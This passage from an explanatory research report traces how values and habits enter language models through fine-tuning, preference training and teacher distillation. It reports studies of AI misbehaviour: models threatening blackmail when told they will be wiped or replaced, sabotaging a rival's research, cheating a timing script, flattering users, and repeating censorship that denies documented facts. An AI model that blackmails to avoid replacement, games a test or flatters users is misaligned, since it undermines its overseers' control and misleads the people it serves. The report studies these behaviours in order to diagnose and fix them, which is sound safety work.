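| Preference labels | 225 | 300 | 75% |

The developer could truthfully call this dataset 70 per cent human, 75 per cent human or 95 per cent synthetic. When tracing a value, the token count is the best guide to whose opinions the model learned to imitate, and the label count is the best guide to whose choices then adjusted those opinions. The token count is more useful when reported separately for each stage, because preference training moves the model away from rejected text. In fine-tuning alone, people wrote 15,000 of the 195,000 trained tokens, or 7.7 per cent.

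These totals can still mislead about a particular value. If all 100 human demonstrations are recipes, people wrote none of the trained tokens about immigration. A human label may also carry little information about politics. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in most HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback pairs take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in style. The developer should repeat the count using only examples on the relevant topic.

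### Rows of unknown origin

The developer should label a row with no reliable record "unknown" rather than treat it as human by default. Velutharambath and colleagues asked 44 researchers who had noticed machine text in their crowdsourced data what they did with it. Some gave more than one answer: 57 per cent had excluded it, 27 per cent had kept it with a flag, 25 per cent had set it aside for separate analysis, and 14 per cent had kept it with no special treatment. For tracing values, a flag is best, because deleting a row from the table doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it.

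The date can settle some cases, since nobody could have used ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. For later text, a detector can help, and detectors are now very good at identifying long English passages that a model wrote in full. Desai and colleagues tested them on about 36,000 documents averaging roughly 750 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one.

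Training data often looks different. When a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, the best general models recognised the prose as machine-written only 77 to 81 per cent of the time. Many crowd answers are also much shorter than 750 words. Detection is harder in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 71 per cent of machine-written texts in those languages, and an open detector caught only 36 per cent.

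False positives matter most where machine text is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 crowd answers come from a chatbot and a detector catches 97 of them. If the detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of human answers, it adds about one false positive. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent, it adds 99, and about half of the flagged answers are human. The false positive rate depends partly on how the investigator reads the detector's output. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detector GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as positives raised its false positive rate tenfold.

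When nobody knows who wrote the rows in a large group, the investigator can still estimate the machine-written share by correcting for the detector's errors, without deciding who wrote each row. If the detector flags a fraction f of the group, catches a fraction d of machine text and wrongly flags a fraction e of human text, the machine-written share is about (f − e) / (d − e). If it flags 19.4 per cent and false alarms are negligible, the estimate is 20 per cent for long English texts, where d is 0.97, but 27 per cent for other languages, where d is 0.71. The values of d and e must come from texts like those in the group.

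A detector may also suggest which company's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For models from eight other laboratories, neither it nor Gemini 4 Argon did better than 35 per cent. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs. These guesses belong in a separate column from documented authorship, with the detector's name and version.

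The final count should show any remaining unknowns as a range. If 40 of the 100 human demonstrations in the invented dataset had no reliable record of who wrote them, people would have written between 9,000 and 15,000 of its trained tokens, or 2.9 to 4.8 per cent.

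## Measuring a value and finding the training stage where it appears

Source labels record what went into each stage of training. To find which stage gave the model a disposition, an investigator measures that disposition in several *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The investigator asks every checkpoint the same questions, and a sharp change between two of them narrows the search to the data used in between. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it shows only when a disposition appeared. If demonstrations from a teacher model and from people enter at the same stage, comparing checkpoints can't separate their effects.

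### From answers to numbers

Bhatia and colleagues built their question set from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. GPT-4o turned statements into questions, and a clustering program grouped them by subject. The researchers chose 11 subjects on which people's values clearly differ, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They filtered out questions that didn't depend on values, then drew 50 at random from each subject, for a total of 550.

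Each checkpoint generates five responses to every question. GPT-4o then uses the question, the response and the topic name to classify the response as supportive, neutral or opposed, with a probability for each. Averaging these probabilities gives the model's value on the topic.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro independently classified 25,000 responses, and 93 per cent of its labels matched GPT-4o's.

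Two further numbers describe how a stance changes. Write v(s, t) for the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t. The *drift magnitude* between an earlier checkpoint t₁ and a later one t₂ is

M(s) = v(s, t₂) − v(s, t₁)

The three magnitudes for a topic always add up to zero, because any probability that one stance gains must come from the others. The *drift time* is

D(s) = n / N

where N is the number of training steps between the two checkpoints, and n is the number of steps before the stance first comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Suppose that neutrality on immigration rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.70 over 2,000 steps, and that the interval around the peak runs from 0.66 to 0.74. If neutrality first reaches 0.66 at step 300, the drift magnitude at the peak is 0.40 and the drift time is 0.15.

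Drift time means little for a stance that hardly moves. In one of the preference experiments, support for abortion fell by only 0.01, so its drift time of 0.34 may not mark a real change.

### What supervised fine-tuning sets

Training Llama 3 on WildChat raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The change may have been faster still, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 0.09 is roughly the earliest point at which they could have detected it. Training on Alpaca increased support for immigration, which matches the contents of that dataset, where GPT-4o classified 67 per cent of the relevant examples as supportive. The same contrast between the two datasets appeared in Qwen3 models and on other topics.

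Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a harder test of the idea that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matters most, because researchers usually blame it on preference training. They argue that models learn to give agreeable answers because human raters like them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every released stage of three open models. In one of its three tests, the user describes their beliefs and asks which side of an argument the model supports. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the user's beliefs.

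| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Across all three tests and three models, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

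These percentages make the later stages look less important than they were. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would still match them about half the time in the test above, so only the excess over 50 per cent counts as sycophancy. On that test, Olmo 3 ends with an excess of 43.5 points. About half of that was already in the base model. SFT added 8.0 points, preference training added 2.2, and the final round of reinforcement learning added 11.7, the largest increase after pretraining. For SmolLM3, most of the increase came during midtraining, before SFT began.

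### The value gap in preference data

Preference training on standard datasets also had little effect on the stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured. They trained their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the classic method, uses a reward model and a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point. DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of responses, but SimPO doesn't compare the student with its starting model, and it stops widening the gap once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin.

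The paper describes the resulting drifts as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 under UltraFeedback, but less fair for climate change, where SimPO raised support for action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20.

The researchers' explanation is a small *value gap*, the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected responses in a pair. They measure it as the straight-line distance between the two sets of stance probabilities:

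gap = √[ (s₊ − s₋)² + (n₊ − n₋)² + (o₊ − o₋)² ]

Here s, n and o are the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition, and a plus marks the preferred response and a minus the rejected one. If the preferred response scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the rejected one 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is 0.14. If one response firmly supports immigration and the other firmly opposes it, the gap approaches its maximum of 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets have a very small gap, so a model can learn almost nothing from them about which stance to favour, although it can learn a great deal about how to write.

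Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the algorithms could change stances at all, using answers that Qwen2.5 had been prompted to write for and against each position. They always marked the supportive answer as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answer in another. The table shows how much the rewarded stance increased in the Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
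|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, opposition | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, opposition | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, opposition | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The same preferences therefore changed the model's stances greatly under DPO but very little under PPO. An investigator who knows only that a dataset contained strong opinions can't predict whether the model adopted them.

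Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies stances the fine-tuned model already tends to express and moves it only partway towards others. The abortion figures don't fit this claim well. Opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or below, and by the end the model expressed it in nearly every answer.

It is also hard to know how much of the contrast comes from the algorithms themselves. Following common practice for each method, the researchers set DPO's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, twenty times higher than the rate for PPO and SimPO. They also found that relaxing PPO's penalty allowed larger drifts. PPO seems to have moved the models trained on Alpaca much further, with opposition to immigration rising by 0.37. That figure needs confirming because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions, and at least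 one set is presumably a copying error.

### Gemini with and without its later training

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported a similar comparison on commercial models. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual SFT, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and the other later stages.

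The team compared SFT-only and production models on several kinds of behaviour. They posed dilemmas in which a model could make the wrong choice, and counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat the timing script. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and used automatic raters to look for unwanted behaviour. The two kinds of model scored about the same on all the tests, which the team had not expected.

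Google DeepMind warned against applying the result to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. A company that put more into that stage could get a different result. Another reader asked how the pretrained models score without any SFT. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, though the post's title mentions only SFT.

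The stage where a value appears may not identify its source, because the responses in SFT data often come from models that have already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that their results can't rule out this indirect influence of preference training. If a teacher learned to flatter from human ratings and the student learned it from the teacher's demonstrations, the student's flattery would first appear in the SFT checkpoints, even though it came originally from the raters.

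### Anthropic's diagnosis of blackmail

Anthropic had to work backwards from a finished model to explain why it attempted blackmail in a test. In the test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge is having an affair. Claude 4 models often threatened to expose him. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: faulty safety training, a side effect of other training, and a gap in the safety data. They mainly blamed the gap. Nearly all the safety data was ordinary chat, and none of it showed Claude using tools to act on its own. They think the model therefore fell back on expectations from pretraining and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

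Part of their evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a related test, where the model can sabotage a rival's cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model acted differently when it played another character. The rate was still high under the name Claude, so the name explains only some of the misbehaviour. The test also doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from, which might be science fiction or habits from the model's training in coding.

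The team also tried to change the prior directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well, then fine-tuned it on general chat. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved much less than one trained without them. A larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution produced the fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

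Other experiments support a gap in coverage. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat-based safety exercises, without making the tools useful, misbehaviour in the tests fell faster during training. The team also put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, and behaviour improved in all of them, including one that had never seen the constitution documents. The team took this as evidence against both faulty safety training and a side effect. It is weak evidence against a side effect, because these runs used only harmlessness exercises and left out reinforcement learning for other abilities, one of the most likely sources of such a side effect.

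The larger difficulty is that a fix can work without acting on the cause. Suppose reinforcement learning on coding tasks had taught Claude 4 to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Stories about principled AIs might still have reduced the blackmail by giving the model a strong habit that outweighed the ruthless one. The results would look the same, even though the fault had begun in a different stage. Anthropic's results also include a second, quite different fix, a small set of conversations in which users ask for ethical advice. Since two such different fixes both worked, a fix's success doesn't prove where the fault began.

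OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three training runs of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first run included 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, the second included the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third included neither set. All three models then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

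Training on either set of documents made the model less likely to blackmail than training on neither, though the stories of good behaviour worked better. If stories about wicked AIs can also reduce blackmail, a reduction after training on stories about virtuous AIs is poor evidence that the wicked ones caused the blackmail. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make AI misconduct more prominent to the model. The result doesn't refute Anthropic's diagnosis, because the documents differed from Anthropic's and the three runs were about equal on more realistic tests in which the model acted as an agent. But it does show that Anthropic's comparison of its stories with no stories needs another control. Equally long stories on another theme would separate the effect of the stories' message from the effect of extra training.

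The best evidence that pretraining can create such a prior comes from training models from scratch on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs increased misbehaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut it from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This makes Anthropic's account plausible, though it can't establish what happened in Claude's case.

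A more direct test would run the blackmail scenario on successive checkpoints of Claude 4. If the blackmail rate was high in the earliest checkpoints that could follow the scenario, and safety training then failed to reduce it, that would support the gap explanation. If the rate climbed during training for coding, that would support the side-effect explanation. For now, the gap is the best-supported of the three explanations for Claude, but it shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models. Google DeepMind, for example, traced much of the blackmail in Gemini to the responses of its SFT teacher.

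### Classifier bias

Classifier errors can create a drift, hide one or change its size. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion. The reference labels marked 67.5 per cent of the tweets as opposed, but one model labelled only 27.9 per cent that way and the other two 43.9 per cent. All three mislabelled opposing tweets as neutral, and none of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed this.

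Comparing two checkpoints doesn't cancel this kind of error. Suppose a classifier detects 65 per cent of opposing answers and labels the rest neutral. If the true share of opposing answers rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the measured share rises from 13 to 39 per cent, so the drift appears to be 26 points instead of 40.

GPT-4o is a much stronger classifier than the models Kotte tested, but an overall agreement rate of 92 per cent doesn't rule out a similar bias. If 80 of the 100 hand-checked responses were neutral and 20 were opposed, GPT-4o could have missed 8 of the 20 and still reached 92 per cent agreement. A check should therefore report agreement separately for each stance. In an extreme case Kotte found, one model's errors cancelled out, so it estimated the share of hateful tweets exactly right, at 43.0 per cent, while missing 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 24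 per cent of the others.

The name of the topic can also mislead a classifier. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to reward answers that opposed racism, measured opposition to racism rose by 0.15, but measured support for it rose by 0.18. The classifier, GPT-4o, was given only the word "racism" as the topic, so it probably sometimes counted anti-racist answers as supportive. The training is unlikely to have made the model more racist. Stating the position in full, such as "racial discrimination is acceptable", should reduce this confusion.

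### Prompt wording

A model's stance also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three sets of political questions to six leading models and varied only the asker's stated identity. Across 30,990 responses, the models' political answers shifted with the asker in ways a fixed ideology could not explain. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) summarizes earlier questionnaire studies as finding that answers depend more on the prompt than on the model.

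Asking identical questions at every checkpoint doesn't fully solve this, because sycophancy also changes during training. The question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" suggests that the asker might want to. A model that becomes more sycophantic will agree more often, which will look like a drift against immigration. One safeguard is to add a mirror-image question, such as whether to open the gates and welcome more immigrants. If the model says yes to both, it has become more sycophantic, and its view of immigration may not have changed.

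### Missing checkpoints

Most developers release only the finished model, and a missing checkpoint can reverse a conclusion about what a training stage did. In one test, Yang and colleagues measured how often models abandon a correct answer when users push back. SmolLM3's rate was 65.9 per cent for the base model, 24.5 per cent at the end of midtraining and 53.4 per cent after SFT, so SFT more than doubled it. If the developers hadn't released the midtraining checkpoint, SFT would appear to have lowered the rate.

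Starting from the wrong checkpoint can also lead researchers to credit the wrong training stage. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty against kindness, for example when someone asks an expert about a bad cake, in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two preference datasets with two algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback moved both models towards informative answers more than HH-RLHF did, but the difference between Qwen and Llama remained whichever dataset and algorithm were used.

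The researchers take this as a sign that the base model and its pretraining data matter most. However, they started from the "Instruct" versions, which Alibaba and Meta had already fine-tuned. The lasting difference could have come from either company's fine-tuning, and finding out would require training from the base models.

### Revealing a disposition or creating it

Yang and colleagues had to discard incoherent base-model responses before scoring the rest. In a stance test, a classifier may count such responses as neutral, which can hide a preference the model learned in pretraining. That preference may first show up in the scores after SFT teaches the model to answer properly, and SFT will seem to have created it.

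Training each of several base models on each of several datasets helps to tell these cases apart. If one base model takes different stances after training on different datasets, as happened with WildChat and Alpaca, SFT did more than uncover a single existing view. Any difference that remains between two base models after identical training must have come from before that training.

Growing ability can also reveal a disposition. Google DeepMind found that Olmo 3, after SFT, almost never noticed that it had an opportunity for blackmail, so its low blackmail rate says little about its willingness. The overall rate is a product:

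P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmail | notices)

Suppose a model notices an opportunity to act on a value 10 per cent of the time and takes it in half of those cases, for an overall rate of 5 per cent. After further training in reasoning, it notices the opportunity 80 per cent of the time and still takes it in half of those cases. The overall rate rises to 40 per cent, and an investigator who looks only at that number will wrongly attribute the disposition to the reasoning data, when the model already had it.

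## Replacing one teacher with another and retraining

To separate the effects of sources that enter training at the same stage, a developer can run a *retraining test*, in which they retrain the model with one source removed or replaced and measure the disposition again. To test the neutrality that a model picked up from WildChat, they would have a model other than GPT-3.5 answer the same questions, then retrain on those answers.

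Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that removing suspect answers, rather than replacing them, often works "surprisingly poorly". When the team deletes the examples that show a bad habit and retrains, the new model frequently still has the habit. In June 2026 the team published a method for finding out why, called *post-training diffing*.

The team calls the habits it studied *hereditary traits*. An older term for the process is *passive inheritance*, which Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues introduced in *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024). It refers to changes in a student trained on a teacher's outputs when nobody selected those outputs to produce the changes.

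### Seven explanations for a habit that survives filtering

The team chose three behaviours that Gemini shows after SFT and that some other models lack. The first is negative emotion. The testers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and an AI judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. The second is date confusion. The testers give the model 800 prompts that ask it to summarise documents from 2026, and measure the share of responses in which it doubts that this is the current year. The third is blackmail, measured with a modified version of the scenario in which an AI learns of an affair and that it will soon be replaced.

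There are seven candidate explanations for why such a habit might survive filtering:

| Explanation | How the habit survives | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Faint versions of the habit get past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Much stricter filtering makes no difference |
| Subliminal learning | The trait passes through unrelated data between models with the same starting weights | The trait passes between models with different starting weights |
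| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it has read about Gemini | The habit remains in a student that doesn't think it is Gemini |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers suggest the sort of assistant that would have the habit | A few specific answers account for the whole habit |
| Gap in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the student falls back on its pretraining prior | The habit changes with the teacher while the prompts stay the same |
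| Bad prompts | Certain prompts produce the habit, whoever answers them | The same |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would leave the habit in place | The habit disappears after training on another developer's data |

### The procedure

Post-training diffing needs two SFT pipelines, only one of which produces the habit, with different base models, prompts and answers. Google DeepMind compared the pipelines for Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3 in three steps.

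1. Train the Gemini base model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If the habit remains, then either pretraining fixed it or both sets of prompts leave a gap that the two base models fill differently. If it disappears, Gemini's pretraining can't be enough to produce it.
2. Train the Gemini base model on Olmo's prompts again, this time with answers from a finished Gemini model. If the habit remains, Gemini's own prompts aren't needed to produce it. If it disappears, the prompts may be responsible, but so may some answers that were in Gemini's original data and have no counterpart in the new set.
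3. If the habit disappeared in the first step and remained in the second, the answers must be the cause, because nothing else differed between the two runs. Mix answers from both sources on the same prompts and retrain, to find out which answers carry the habit.

Keeping the prompts fixed lets a developer swap any number of answers without shrinking the data set. Deletion works poorly when any sufficiently large portion of the data can produce a habit, because deleting a few examples leaves the habit in place and deleting most of them leaves so little data that the model overfits to it. A swap also changes the model more than a deletion does, since the new answers train it to do something else.

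### Which habits followed the teacher

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. The first was the original set from Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one each. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model separately on each set and tested the students and most of the teachers for the three habits.

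Date confusion and blackmail remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and disappeared when Olmo wrote them. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores again rose and fell with their teachers' scores. These two habits therefore came mostly from the teachers' answers. Neither Gemini's pretraining nor its SFT prompts alone can explain them.

The results are also evidence against subliminal learning here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and Anthropic's number-sequence experiments found that effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often. Google DeepMind takes this mismatch as a sign that only some of a teacher's traits transfer through these prompts.

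Training a Gemini student on Olmo's answers changed what it did when it noticed a chance to blackmail someone, as well as how often it noticed one. Olmo itself hardly ever notices such chances, so the student might also have become too weak to notice them. But a check found that it noticed only slightly less often than the other students, and when it did notice, it was the least likely of them to use the chance.

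Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. The cause could be something missing from Gemini's prompts or frustrating exchanges that occur only in Gemini's data, but the team can't tell which from this experiment. Pretraining seems to contribute too, because the Olmo base model showed much less negative emotion than the Gemini base model after both had trained on Olmo's data. If a single "Gemini personality" produced all three habits, they should have changed together, so the team considers that simple version of the persona explanation unlikely.

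### Swapping and deleting small groups of answers

The next step was to find out which of the 10,000 answers mattered. The team first mixed the two sets at random to get a baseline. If every answer contributed equally, a student with a fraction p of Gemini answers would score

(1 − p) × A + p × B

where A is the score with only Olmo's answers and B is the score with only Gemini's. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers increased. Blackmail was noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed to be enough to produce it.

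A group of answers matters more than average if swapping it changes the score by more than this formula predicts. Suppose, with invented scores, that A is 0 per cent and B is 40 per cent. Swapping 540 of the 10,000 answers should then change the score by about 2 points. If it changes the score by 30 points, those 540 answers matter much more than average.

The team guessed at groups that might matter and used an AI judge to pick them out. For blackmail, the important group was the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play. For date confusion, it was the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Both groups gave the same pattern:

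| Answers to the chosen group | Answers to all other prompts | Habit in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Gemini's | Present, almost unchanged |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Olmo's | Absent |

Google DeepMind calls these groups sufficient and necessary for the habits. They are sufficient, since about 5 to 7 per cent of the data can introduce the habit by itself. But "necessary" is too strong, because the habit remained after the team deleted the whole group, so the other Gemini answers can evidently produce it too. Examples of a different model behaving differently in the same situations (540 or 734 of them) did remove the habit.

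The role-play answers and the rest of Gemini's answers are therefore redundant, like the two interchangeable teachers discussed earlier, so leave-one-out would give the role-play answers almost no credit. A developer who only tried deletion would conclude that these answers have nothing to do with blackmail. The swap shows that they are a good place to intervene, which is more useful to someone who wants to fix the model.

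The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so a student that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail. This is plausible, but role-play can hardly be the only route. Almost every group of answers the team tried affected blackmail, particularly when the team added a few Gemini answers to a set that was otherwise Olmo's. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, raised the blackmail rate, even though at least one of the two models had refused each of those requests. Date confusion was more specific, in that no group except the date prompts affected it by more than the formula predicted.

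Finding the right group took guesswork, and it isn't obvious in advance that role-play should matter for blackmail. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) ran a contest that shows how hard such guesses are. Entrants predicted how fine-tuning a model to show more or less of one of 24 tendencies would change the others. The best entries achieved a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the real results, where 0 means no information and about 0.85 was the highest possible score. An investigator should expect to try many groups before finding one that matters, and should confirm any success with fresh training runs, because one of many noisy comparisons will look impressive by luck.

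### The same test on open models

Outsiders can't retrain Gemini, so an independent researcher repeated the test on models that anyone can download, using LoRA and 20,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts. In each case the teacher and student came from different model families, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

In the negative-emotion experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B taught the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. The researcher deleted all 1,011 answers in which an AI judge found any trace of negative emotion, but the student still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Combining several passes of the judge raised the deletions to 1,988 and lowered the average only to 0.63. Both averages were well above that of a student taught by Llama 3.1 70B but far below Gemma's own, and most of the Gemma-taught student's outbursts were mild.

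This seems to contradict the Gemini experiment, where changing the teacher hardly affected negative emotion. One possible reason is that the Gemini base model already had some of this habit from pretraining, which left less for a teacher to add. The same trait can come from the teacher in one student and mostly from pretraining in another.

The researcher also tested whether the student was negative because it had learned that it was Gemma. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it remained just as negative. For this habit and this pair of models, this is strong evidence against the explanation based on a persona from pretraining.

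Blackmail was harder to reproduce. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run, but the Qwen base student did so in at most 1 per cent of runs after training on the teacher's answers. The researcher then switched to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model already trained for chat. In the version of the scenario where the company's plans conflict with the model's assigned goal, Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5 per cent (7 of 150 responses) to 26 per cent (116 of 450). Someone who had tested only the Qwen student would have concluded that blackmail doesn't pass from teacher to student. It is unclear why the two students differed, since both engaged with the scenario.

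Deletion and replacement again had different effects. The judge flagged 844 of the 20,000 prompts as role-play. The blackmail rate was 25.8 per cent with the teacher's answers to all the prompts and 26.2 per cent with the flagged prompts deleted. When the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B answered the flagged prompts instead, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

After retraining, the student still blackmailed in 8.7 per cent of runs, about four times the 2 per cent rate of Qwen, its replacement teacher. The better comparison is with Nemotron before any of this training, when it blackmailed in 4.7 per cent of runs. The replacement removed about four-fifths of the increase from that starting rate, (25.8 − 8.7) / (25.8 − 4.7). It may have removed all of it, because the starting rate was measured from 7 cases in 150, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent.

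### Denial of facts about China

The third habit in the replication is closer to a value. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen or the treatment of the Uyghurs, Qwen3.5 9B often refuses to answer or repeats the claims of Chinese state media. Across 90 questions, the researcher found that Qwen actively denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts. The researcher used the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, an American model, as the student because Qwen's own base model already showed much of the censorship.

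After training on Qwen's answers, the Llama student denied about 35 per cent of the facts, up from about 1 per cent. The training data had been filtered to remove rollouts sensitive for China, but a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000. The student picked up the denials from Qwen's answers to other questions, which could include general political questions that the filter would have left in place.

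The researcher then wrote 660 extra prompts about China and added them to the 20,000. With Qwen's answers to the extra prompts, the student's denial rate rose to 48 per cent. With answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on this subject, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, so adding a modest number of good, targeted examples again achieved a reduction that deletion couldn't.

The rise from 1 to 35 per cent probably overstates how much censorship the student inherited. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it may deny few facts because it asserts little. A small model that has just learned to answer confidently will also get some history wrong, even with an honest teacher. A Llama student taught by an honest model on the same 20,000 prompts would be a better baseline. The test could also include equally sensitive questions about other countries to separate censorship from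 ignorance.

### A censored teacher with an uncensored student

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used that kind of control in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* and found no inherited censorship. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on answers by DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve its financial reasoning. They work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells AI to businesses, and the student is one of its products. CTGT has an interest in the answer because the result helps American firms argue for distilling from cheaper Chinese models, as Semafor's *censorship in chinese ai models can be undone new research shows* points out.

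The test paired each question about China with one about a similar event elsewhere. For example, a question about the Great Leap Forward famine was paired with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The *matched gap* is the score for the answer about China minus the score for the answer to the paired question, so a model that avoids all painful subjects equally has a gap of zero.

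On 76 pairs about core political topics, DeepSeek's gap was 45.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.4 before training and −1.4 after training on DeepSeek's text. Another copy, trained on its own corrected answers, had a gap of 0.3. When Yu and colleagues added 76 pairs about politically awkward economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at banks in Henan, DeepSeek's gap was 32.0 and the gaps for all three versions of GPT-OSS-120B were between 2.6 and 3.9.

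This is good evidence that the student didn't inherit anything close to its teacher's censorship, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Two versions of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, neither taught by DeepSeek, had gaps of 3.7 and −3.2, so differences of several points can arise without a censored teacher. Those two gaps were measured on fewer than half as many pairs, however.

The study and the replication differ in almost every part of the design:

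| | Open replication | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5 9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama 3.2 3B, base model | GPT-OSS-120B, already trained as an assistant |
| Prompts | 20,000 from Olmo's general mix | Financial reasoning |
| Text the student imitated | Whole answers, using LoRA at a high learning rate | DeepSeek's continuations of financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Gap between matched questions |
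| Before and after | 1% and about 35% | +0.4 and −1.4 |

A fully trained student already has settled ways of answering political questions, while a base model still has to learn them, which may explain part of the difference. Prior training can't protect a student completely, though, because Nemotron had also been trained for chat and still picked up blackmail from Gemma.

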